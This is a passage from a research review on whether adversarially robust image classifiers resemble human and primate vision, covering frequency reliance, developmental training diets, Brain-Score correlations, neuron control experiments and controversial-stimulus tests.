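The test itself may cause part of the widening. Gavrikov and Keuper point out that adversarially trained networks do poorly on low-contrast images even without noise. Suppose one network scores 90% without noise and another scores 55%. The first has to lose 40 points to reach the 50% threshold, and the second only 5. Weak noise in almost any band could push the second network below the threshold, which would make its channel look wide. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore divide each network's accuracy by its accuracy on the noise-free, low-contrast images.

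The correlations with robustness are also weak evidence. Subramanian and colleagues report that three properties of the channel explain 66% of the variation in robustness among adversarially trained networks, but they list only ten training budgets, including zero. With ten networks, three random numbers per network would explain about a third of the variation on average. The PGD budget was 0.1 on a 0–1 scale, more than six times RobustBench's ImageNet budget. At that strength, ordinary networks have almost no accuracy left, so differences in their robustness would be hard to see.

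### Reliance on coarse detail

In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) tested more directly how much a network relies on coarse detail. They added the coarse detail from one picture, such as a ship, to the fine detail from another, such as a frog. They then raised the frequency dividing coarse from fine, which gave the ship a growing share of the detail, until the network was equally likely to choose either label. A network that switches to "ship" at a lower dividing frequency relies more on coarse detail.

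One of the networks they tested had learned to match the responses of mouse V1. On 32 × 32 images, it switched at about 5.9 cycles per image, compared with about 8.4 for an ordinary network. It was also harder to fool. The smallest perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label averaged 3.09/255, versus 1.34/255 for the ordinary network. Both averages are larger than the medians from the earlier mouse study, partly because forcing one particular wrong label takes a larger perturbation than causing any mistake.

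The researchers then compared 11 robust CIFAR-10 networks, seven of them trained for adversarial robustness, with six ordinary ones. For every robust network, the smallest successful perturbations were coarser than those for ordinary networks, and networks that needed larger perturbations tended to need coarser ones. This was close to inevitable for one of the 11, which had a fixed blur in front, so only a coarse perturbation could succeed. The result is more informative for the adversarially trained networks because they had no such blur. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a related pattern inside networks, where the preferred frequencies of units in robust models are closer to those of V1 neurons.

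This is compatible with the wide channels in the masking experiment, because a network can give more weight to coarse detail and still be sensitive to noise at many frequencies. The result doesn't show that relying on coarse detail causes the robustness. When Shao, Ren and colleagues steered networks towards low frequencies, robustness improved only modestly, if at all. The networks trained against attacks also did worse on corrupted images than the other robust networks, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that using too few frequencies harms accuracy.

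### A simulated childhood

Infants begin with blurry, low-contrast, weakly coloured vision, which improves over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) gave networks a similar start. They fitted smooth curves to measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used the curves to degrade the training images. The simulated age rises by one, two or four months with each pass through the training set, depending on the version, and the sharpness, contrast and colour of the images change with it.

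**Sharpness.** Each image gets a Gaussian blur with standard deviation

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × a)

where w is the image width in pixels and a is visual acuity, with normal adult vision (20/20) equal to 1. For an image 224 pixels wide, σ is 9.0 pixels at 20/600 vision, 1.5 at 20/100 and 0.3 at 20/20.

**Contrast.** The program splits the image into striped patterns of different frequencies and deletes every pattern whose power is below a threshold:

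T = P_max × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest pattern, C is contrast sensitivity (from 0 to 1) at age t in months, and β and λ are constants, set to 0.0001 and 150 in the main version. If C is 0.5 at some age before 150 months, the program deletes every pattern with less than 1/20,000 of the strongest one's power. The threshold falls to zero as C approaches 1. Fine detail in photographs usually has little power, so this step also removes much of it, but it keeps strong fine patterns and deletes faint coarse ones.

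**Colour.** Each pixel is a mixture of its grey and full-colour values, and the share of colour grows with age.

With all three, a ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs reached a shape bias of 90% in the version most favourable to shape, compared with 34% for ordinary training. A milder version had a shape bias of 70% and was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, at 65.0% against 63.0%. Lu and colleagues trained further networks to see which parts of the diet mattered:

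| What developed during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 34% |
| Sharpness | 41% |
| Sharpness and colour | 44% |
| Contrast | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Each altered training diet was tested in only one run, but the difference between the effects of contrast and sharpness is large. Earlier researchers had concentrated on blur, which had little effect by itself in these runs.

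The order of the stages also mattered. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network saw the same degradations in random order, its shape bias was lower for most of training. *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* suggests caution about staged training in general, because networks that moved gradually from blurred to sharp images ended up no better at recognising the most blurred ones than networks that had never seen blur. Networks that saw both kinds throughout beat people by about 10%. Lu and colleagues' network, however, stayed close to human accuracy on blurred images, possibly because some random blur remained in its training images at every age. That can't be the whole reason, because the ordinary network had the same random blur and did much worse.

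A second test uses scenes whose parts together form a hidden shape, such as a bird made out of clouds. The most shape-biased diet-trained network named the hidden shape in 36.2% of the pictures, compared with 14.3% for a ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images and 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training on style-transferred images can therefore produce a high shape bias on the cue-conflict test without much ability to recognise an object from its overall arrangement.

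### The staged diet under attack

Lu and colleagues also attacked their networks. Under the strongest PGD attack they used, the main diet-trained network had 39% accuracy and the ordinary network had 11%. Under the one-step sign attack, their accuracies were 40% and 17%.

Both attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.001 on a 0–1 scale, about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale. RobustBench's limit for ImageNet is 4/255, nearly 16 times as large. The VOneNet also looked robust at a quarter of a step, but its accuracy was close to chance at 4/255. These attacks are too weak to show whether the diet-trained network would fail in the same way.

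The paper calls the diet a competitive alternative to adversarial training, which took 4.6 times as much computation. The evidence for that claim comes mostly from tests on images damaged in other ways. The adversarially trained controls performed well against the white-box attacks. The diet-trained network did better on what the paper calls black-box attacks, but these were several kinds of random noise, with no search for the most harmful pattern. The result is useful for dealing with noisy cameras, but it provides little evidence about resistance to an attacker.

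Development of contrast gave the most protection here as well. The only reported result for the shuffled control is its shape bias, so it isn't known whether the order of the stages affects robustness. Because the finished network is an ordinary ResNet-50, running AutoAttack on it at 4/255 would be straightforward.

### Training on human attention and similarity judgements

A loss can also use human behaviour directly. In one approach, people mark the parts of a picture that help them recognise the object. Training then penalises the network when the pixels that most affect its answer lie outside those parts.

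Whether this should help against attacks depends on what the penalty compares. A one-step attack raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Suppose the gradients in four regions of a picture are 1, 1, 1 and 1, and people mark only the first region. Gradients of 4, 0, 0 and 0 would satisfy a penalty that compares only the pattern. The sum is still 4, so an attack of the same size does as much damage as before, but all of it comes from changes to the marked region. The perturbation might make more sense to a person, but the multi-resolution defence also had meaningful perturbations and was not very robust. To make the network harder to fool, training would also have to reduce the sum.

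Heat maps of the image regions behind each decision showed that Lu and colleagues' diet-trained network relied more on the object than their adversarially trained network did. However, only the adversarially trained network's training had prepared it for white-box attacks.

Researchers can also show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. The answers give a table of similarities between pictures, which a network can learn to match as it would a table from brain recordings. These judgements are easier to collect than recordings. But if people see only ordinary photographs, their judgements constrain the network's responses to slightly altered photographs no more than the recordings did. Any gain in robustness would be a side effect, and confirming it would require testing the trained network with a strong attack.

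### Whether more data is enough

Networks might come to see like people without special training methods if they trained on enough images. A 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The size of the training set mattered more than the design of the network. Standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images came close to human accuracy or exceeded it, although the people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds.

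Similar accuracy doesn't mean similar vision, so the researchers also measured whether people and networks failed on the same images. Their measure, error consistency, corrects for agreement by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a person and a network are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of images. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so their error consistency is 0.5. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on only five of the 17 image sets, including sketches and silhouettes. Error consistency depends on more than the number of training images. CLIP, trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, made errors much more like people's than a network trained on 300 million images without text.

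Geirhos (2022) warns of a "biological realism trap" in *Do machines see like humans?*, an essay on these results. Aeroplanes fly without feathers, and none of the networks with the most human-like errors was especially faithful to biology. This is a fair point about distorted images, but the original study deliberately left out adversarial robustness, and the training with stylised images showed that progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other.

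Large multimodal models, which handle both images and text, also did poorly on the hidden shapes in Lu and colleagues' test. GPT-4o named the shape in 15.2% of the pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2%. Later models may do better, and the comparison was not quite fair. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly asked the models to find the shape, but the prompt printed in the paper only asks for an ImageNet class, so a model that named the scene had followed the instruction.

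Training on more photographs may not be enough to remove adversarial examples. If a fragile pattern helps to predict the label, as Ilyas and colleagues found, a larger training set will contain more evidence that it helps, and ordinary training does not penalise the network for using it. More data could still remove the network's reliance on patterns that work only in one collection, and errors that come from memorising particular images.

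The 2021 study may also explain why changing a network's design so often achieves little. Two very different networks trained on the same pictures made more similar mistakes than two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized-ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks with the same training data find the same shortcuts, which would also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. Scale appears to help against attackers when combined with adversarial training, which penalises the fragile shortcuts directly, and the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench used both.

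## Whether human-likeness and robustness go together across models

If human-like vision makes a network harder to fool, the most human-like networks should also be among the most robust. Researchers can check this by scoring many existing networks on both human-likeness and robustness. They can also test the reverse by checking whether networks trained only to resist attack have come to resemble human or monkey vision. The two tests can give different results, because robust networks might all be somewhat human-like while many human-like networks remain easy to fool.

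### Brain-Score against AutoAttack

The broadest test of the first kind is a 2025 workshop paper by Hoak, Li and McDaniel, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They used Brain-Score, a public library of networks and of benchmarks that compare networks with biological vision. They scored 144 networks on 105 benchmarks of three kinds:

- **Neural** benchmarks compare a network's internal activity with recordings or scans of visual areas such as V1, V4 and IT.
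- **Behavioural** benchmarks compare its answers and mistakes with people's.
- **Engineering** benchmarks mostly measure its accuracy on difficult pictures, such as blurred or low-contrast ones.

They then attacked every network with AutoAttack at three budgets. For each kind of score, the table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy the average explained.

| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
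|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

Only the figures of 4% or more are statistically significant. Even 9.4% corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, well below the 0.73 that the VOneNet study found between robustness and the V1 score among networks without adversarial training.

All three links weaken as the attack gets stronger. This suggests that they are partly due to clean accuracy, which matters more under weak attacks. At the smallest budget, the strongest link was with the engineering benchmarks, which measure accuracy most directly.

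The figures also depend on which networks are in the library. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 118 networks, Hoak and colleagues reported maximums of 13% for neural scores, 7.1% for behavioural scores and 27% for engineering scores.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. The neural benchmark that best predicted robustness at 1/255 measured how well a network matched V2's responses to natural-looking textures. The best engineering benchmarks tested whether a network classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict. Benchmarks based on fMRI tended to correlate most negatively with robustness. Hoak and colleagues conclude that networks that process shape and texture more as people do are harder to fool.

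That conclusion needs some caution, because about 16 of the 315 correlations (105 benchmarks at three budgets) would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if no benchmark had any real link to robustness. Adversarial training could also explain the shape result. It raises shape bias, so the adversarially trained networks in the sample could produce the correlation even if shape bias itself gives no protection.

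The same problem affects a map in which Hoak and colleagues placed networks with similar benchmark scores close together. The robust networks formed a tight cluster, while the fragile ones were scattered. Hoak and colleagues take this as a sign that a specific kind of alignment leads to robustness, but the robust networks might also have clustered because engineers trained them in the same way.

### The excluded VOne networks

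Hoak and colleagues left out seven VOne networks, which have a model of V1 as their first stage, because AutoAttack did not run properly on them. They attribute this to altered or masked gradients, and suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated how robust these networks are.

The exclusion kept the scores comparable, but the test was meant to show whether resembling the brain helps, and the excluded networks had been built specifically to imitate the brain. Their exclusion also isn't evidence that they are fragile, since the original VOneNet kept part of its robustness with the noise switched off. The comparison could have included them by using an attack that averaged over the noise.

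The study's small perturbation budgets are another limitation. Hoak and colleagues deliberately kept them well below RobustBench's 4/255, because a standard attack would reduce the accuracy of most of the 144 networks to nearly zero and leave little variation to explain. But a network that ranks high under such weak attacks may have little robustness at 4/255, as was true of the original VOneNet.

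A correlation across models cannot show what would happen if an engineer made a particular network more human-like. Shao, Ren and colleagues found this when they steered networks towards the human frequency band.

### Images made with robust networks

The reverse test has produced more favourable results, many of them from images that researchers generated using a network. A network's gradient shows which small changes to an image would most affect its answer. Those changes usually look like noise to a person if the network is an ordinary one, but they often follow the edges and parts of objects if it was adversarially trained.

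This is probably because training on attacked images favours patterns that are hard to reverse, which people can often see too, and the gradient then points mainly towards changes in those patterns. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Tsipras and colleagues, among others, as evidence that images optimised to control adversarially trained networks also affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo provide a strong example in their experiments that changed people's answers.

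A second test uses model metamers, images that produce the same response in a network as a photograph does, even if they look nothing like it. To make one from a photograph of a dog, for example, a researcher can start from noise and adjust the pixels until a chosen layer's response matches its response to the photograph. If the network discards the same information as human vision, a person should still see a dog.

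Feather and colleagues (2023) found that people recognised metamers from robust networks more easily than those from ordinary ones. However, Qian, Geisler and Wei summarise the same study as showing that robustness alone did not predict how recognisable a network's metamers were (*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, 2025). Reznik and colleagues add that the metamers people recognised were generally those that other networks also recognised. This suggests that each network ignores some differences that people and other networks do not.

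A third comparison involves peripheral vision. MIT CSAIL's *The benefits of peripheral vision for machines* describes a 2022 study in which Harrington and Deza rebuilt photographs from noise using three models: an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and Texforms, designed to imitate parts of human peripheral vision. People looked at the centre of a screen while images appeared off to the side. In one task they picked the odd image out of a rapid series, and in another they decided which of two peripheral images matched one in the centre.

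Far from the centre of their vision, people mostly could not distinguish the originals from the versions made with Texforms or the robust network, but they could still distinguish them from the versions made with the ordinary network. Their mistakes also varied with position in a similar way for Texforms and the robust network. So the robust network seems to discard some of the same detail as human peripheral vision.

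Harrington and Deza hope that adding an artificial periphery would make a network robust without adversarial training. Their experiment didn't test this. In experiments by Vuyyuru and colleagues, uneven retinal sampling made networks only slightly more robust.

### Predicting neurons and controlling them

Adversarially trained networks also predict some brain recordings better. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports better predictions of V1 responses for both network designs it tested. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* finds, across many networks, that adversarial robustness was the only measure that predicted how well a network matched neurons' responses to naturalistic images. Accuracy on unusual pictures, the more common measure of generalisation, did not reliably predict this match.

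Elsewhere the advantage appears only when experimenters use the network to control neurons. Prince, Lo and colleagues (2025) compared two models of macaque IT neurons by how well each could control the neurons' firing. A related abstract, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, describes an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one that predicted responses to natural images almost equally well. For each recording site, the researchers used each network to make a series of images that should raise or lower the site's activity in steps, then showed them to the same monkey the next day. The robust network's images changed the firing precisely as intended, and the two networks differed greatly in how well they controlled it.

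A conference summary, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), extends the result to an adversarially trained vision transformer. Intended and measured activity correlated above 0.8 at some sites. The images from the adversarially trained networks looked more "shape-like" than those from the other networks, which looked more "texture-like".

A simplified example shows how two networks can predict a neuron's responses equally well but differ so much in control. Suppose one coarse pattern varies a lot across photographs, with a standard deviation of 1, and one fine pattern varies very little, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The neuron's response rises by 1 for each unit of the coarse pattern and does not depend on the fine one. A fitted model correctly gives the coarse pattern a weight of 1 but wrongly gives the fine one a weight of 10.

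This error hardly matters on photographs, where the fine pattern varies so little that the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.995 with the neuron's responses. But suppose an experimenter uses the model to find the change of size 1 that would raise the neuron's response the most. Almost all of that change is in the fine pattern, and the model predicts a rise of about 10, but the neuron's response rises by only 0.1.

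The same model could still correctly predict the effect of a better model's image if that image changed only the coarse pattern. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, which uses a simplified linear model to explain the results, lists this among the findings of Prince and colleagues' larger study, in which some networks that could not drive neurons could still predict which images from other networks would. Networks that failed at control also tended to add fine detail that had little effect on the neurons.

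An adversarial attack can also exploit the false weight on the fine pattern. Adversarial training therefore reduces such weights, which can improve control without improving predictions on ordinary photographs. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) applies a similar idea to human brain scans, examining whether adversarial robustness separates competing brain models better than their accuracy at predicting the scans does.

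### Agreement on ordinary pictures

The evidence is less favourable when researchers compare how brains and networks sort a fixed set of pictures. Qian and colleagues designed a measure for this, called decision-variable correlation. It has three steps:

1. For two categories, such as cars and planes, find the direction in a brain's or network's activity that best separates them.
2. Measure how far each picture's response lies along that direction. This gives the strength of the evidence for "car" over "plane" in each picture.
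3. Within each category, calculate the correlation between the evidence from the two systems, then average over categories and pairs.

Suppose a monkey's neurons give four car pictures scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, where any positive number means "car". One network gives them 8, 6, 4 and 2, and another gives them 2, 4, 6 and 8. Both networks classify all four pictures correctly. The first network's scores have a correlation of 1 with the monkey's because the same cars are easy and difficult for both, while the second network's have a correlation of −1 because its order of difficulty is reversed.

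Noise in the recordings would lower the correlation even between identical brains. Qian and colleagues corrected for this by splitting each system's neurons or units into halves. If the correlation between the monkey's two halves is 0.64, the correlation between the network's two halves is 1, and the correlation between monkey and network is 0.24, the corrected value is 0.24/√(0.64 × 1), or 0.30.

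The researchers used recordings from V4 and IT in two macaques that had seen 3,200 pictures of objects.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 networks with ordinary ImageNet training, with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks, with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger or multimodal datasets, with the monkeys | 0.24 |
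| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks much more like one another but no more like the monkeys. That would also explain Hoak and colleagues' cluster of robust networks without assuming that a brain-like quality protected them.

The difference between 0.27 and 0.29 is too small to show that adversarial training made networks less like monkeys. The figure for agreement between monkeys comes from one pair of animals, with 100 neurons from each. The pictures had no adversarial perturbations, so the test didn't measure whether networks and monkeys respond similarly to the small changes that adversarial training targets.

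Qian and colleagues' analysis also affects the earlier comparisons based on error consistency. If the accuracies of two observers differ by d, their error consistency cannot exceed (1 − d)²/(1 + d²). With a gap of 30 percentage points, the maximum is 0.45, however similar the observers' vision is. A network trained on more data may therefore seem to make more human-like mistakes partly because its accuracy is closer to people's.

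### How to make a controversial image

Ordinary photographs are a weak test of agreement because people and good classifiers both get most of them right. Reznik and colleagues instead searched for "controversial stimuli", images on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, and then asked people which network was right. The approach comes from a 2020 study by Golan and colleagues that used handwritten digits and small CIFAR-10 pictures.

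For each image, the researchers picked two networks and gave each a different target category. For example, they might want network 1 to see a lion and network 2 a garbage truck. They searched for an image x that minimised

−log p₁(lion | x) − log p₂(garbage truck | x)

If network 1 gives "lion" a probability of 0.9 but network 2 gives "garbage truck" only 0.1, the total is about 2.4. If both probabilities are 0.9, it is about 0.2. The search therefore has to find an image for which both probabilities are high.

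Changing pixels freely can produce patterns that nobody recognises, which often happened in the 2020 study when both networks were robust. Reznik and colleagues therefore made their images with BigGAN, a network trained to generate pictures in ImageNet's categories. BigGAN turns a list of random numbers and a mixture of categories into a picture. The search adjusted 128 of those numbers, plus two that set the balance between the target categories.

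An evolutionary algorithm ran the search for up to 500 rounds, generating 22 candidates at a time and drawing the next ones from near those that scored best. It used only the networks' output probabilities, so gradient masking could not interfere.

The researchers used four adversarially trained networks, which form six pairs, and eight categories, which form 56 ordered pairs of targets. They kept the three most controversial images for each combination of network pair and target pair, 1,008 in all.

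These images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they have no original photograph, no perturbation budget and no correct label except the one people give them.

### People's judgements of the controversial images

Sixty people took part online, and ten of them judged each image. They chose between the two target categories, with no time limit, and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Nobody told them that the two options came from different networks.

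People mostly agreed with one another. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine viewers 85.0 to 86.8% of the time, depending on which network's images the researchers counted. This is the noise ceiling, the best score a network could reasonably be expected to reach.

| Network | Agreement with people on images that targeted it |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
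| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

Ambiguous pictures can't explain these scores. On images that all ten viewers put in the same category, the networks agreed with them 45.3 to 54.5% of the time. When people were certain, agreement was 48.0 to 52.6%. A finer analysis that accounted for how strongly people and networks preferred an answer found a weak positive relationship for the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, but not for the two transformers.

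The four scores had to average 50%. The two networks behind each image gave opposite answers and people had to choose one, so each human answer matched exactly one of the two networks.

Individual networks' scores were not fixed in this way. Suppose people judged the images exactly as ResNet-101 did, apart from the usual disagreement between viewers. Whenever ResNet-101 and another network disagreed, the other network would then be the one that departed from human judgement. ResNet-101 would have scored about 86%. Each of the other three would have scored about 14% against ResNet-101 and perhaps 50% against each of the remaining two, for an average of 38%. Reznik and colleagues simulated human answers based on each network in turn, and that network scored 85.5 to 87.9% on the images that targeted it.

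The experiment shows that none of the four networks places its boundaries between categories where people do, but not how far off the boundaries are. Even if all four differed only slightly from people, a thorough search might find the few images on which they disagreed, and their average on those images would still be 50%.

### Networks that the search did not target

Testing adversarial images on networks that were not used to make them gives a fairer measure of the distance between networks and people, because nobody can optimise an image against a particular person's brain either.

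Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. On average, a network agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Pairs of these networks agreed 67.2% of the time, about as often as a network agreed with a person. The four original networks scored 64.6 to 72.0% on images that targeted the others.

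This is much better than chance, so much of the failure on the targeted images was specific to each network. Feather and colleagues' metamers also suggested that networks have individual quirks of this kind. But a substantial gap remained even for networks that the search had not targeted. The search had selected the images because other robust networks disagreed on them, so the gap might be smaller on more typical images.

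Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more with people. This is only weak evidence against a link, because a correlation among 17 networks must reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, and all of the networks were already fairly robust.

The study included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training had brought its networks closer to people. Golan and colleagues' 2020 study offers some evidence that adversarial training can do this. When they made images on which a robust and a non-robust network disagreed, people's judgements tended to match the robust network's. An adversarially trained network can therefore be closer to human judgement than an ordinary one and still differ from it considerably.

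### Whether adversarial training or robustness produces the resemblance

Nearly all the robust networks in these comparisons had gone through adversarial training, so any resemblance to human vision could come from robustness itself or from another effect of the training.

*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) offers one way to separate human-likeness from robustness. As a video plays, a network's responses to successive frames trace a path through the space of possible responses. Earlier experiments had found that the corresponding path is straighter in human perception than in the raw pixels. A straighter path may make it easier to predict what comes next.

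If x_t is the response to frame t, the step from the previous frame is v_t = x_t − x_(t−1). The curvature is the angle between one step and the next, averaged over the video:

c_t = arccos[v_t · v_(t+1) / (‖v_t‖ ‖v_(t+1)‖)]

If two units respond to three frames with (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the angle is 0 degrees. If the third response is (1, 1) instead, the path turns a corner and the angle is 90 degrees.

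Harrington and colleagues found that every adversarially trained object-recognition network they tested had a straighter path at its output than its ordinary counterpart. The path was straighter than in the pixels for most of the adversarially trained networks, but usually more curved than in the pixels for the ordinary ones. Networks built to withstand corrupted or shifted images did not show this straightening.

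VOneNet was the exception. It was reputed to be robust without adversarial training, but its path became far more curved than the path in pixel space at the noise stage of its V1 model. The researchers infer that adversarial training, rather than robustness itself, produces straight paths.

But noise alone could explain much of that curvature. If each frame's response has fresh noise much larger than the real change between frames, the expected angle between successive steps is about 120 degrees, no matter how robust the network is. This is because both steps include the middle frame's noise, with opposite signs. Harrington and colleagues therefore also switched the noise off. The curvature was lower, but it still increased in the layers after the model of V1. This is better evidence for their conclusion, although the VOneNet resists only very small perturbations and so is a weak example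 of a robust network.

Adversarial training does not always produce straight paths either. After adversarial training, networks that label every pixel in a scene still had paths more curved than those of the pixels themselves, perhaps because their output has to follow each movement in the video. Some fixed models of early vision straightened the path without adversarial training. A cleaner test would compare an adversarially trained network with one that was equally robust for another reason, such as a network with a mathematical guarantee of robustness.

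### Stability near photographs and boundaries elsewhere

The favourable and unfavourable results mostly concern different regions of image space. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training directly constrains a network's outputs only near the training photographs.

At the usual ImageNet perturbation budget, the protected region around each photograph extends to an L2 distance of only about 6, while two typical photographs are about 130 apart. In a series of images that gradually turns a photograph of a lion at 0 into a photograph of a truck at 130, training for robustness fixes the network's answer from 0 to 6 and from 124 to 130. The network can switch from "lion" to "truck" anywhere between 6 and 124 without losing any robustness by the usual measure.

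Suppose one network switches at 40, another at 100, and people at 70. The two networks disagree on every image from 40 to 100, though both are perfectly robust near the photographs. People agree with the second network up to 70 and with the first after that. A search for controversial images would find this middle stretch, and each network would agree with people on half of the images, roughly as the real networks did.

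The experiments that control neurons, by contrast, often start from a photograph and test which changes to it affect the neurons' responses. Adversarial training directly shapes a network's response to such changes, so it makes sense that robust networks do well in these experiments. Decision-variable correlation instead tests how a system ranks different unaltered pictures. A network can keep each picture's score stable under small changes and still rank the pictures differently than a monkey does.

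Adversarial training can improve a network's match with human vision well beyond the perturbation sizes used in training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's perturbations changed people's answers at ten times the size limit used to train their network. But the improvement doesn't seem to extend all the way to the boundaries between categories.

The same distinction may explain why Brain-Score predicted robustness so poorly. Most of its benchmarks, like the recordings used to train networks, cover a fixed set of pictures but not slightly altered versions of them.

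Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what the images in each category look like, instead of only learning to tell the categories apart. This training would encourage sensible boundaries even far from the training photographs. In the 2020 study, classifiers of this kind predicted human judgements of digits and small pictures better than ordinary ones did, but we don't yet know whether their boundaries on ImageNet would be more like people's.
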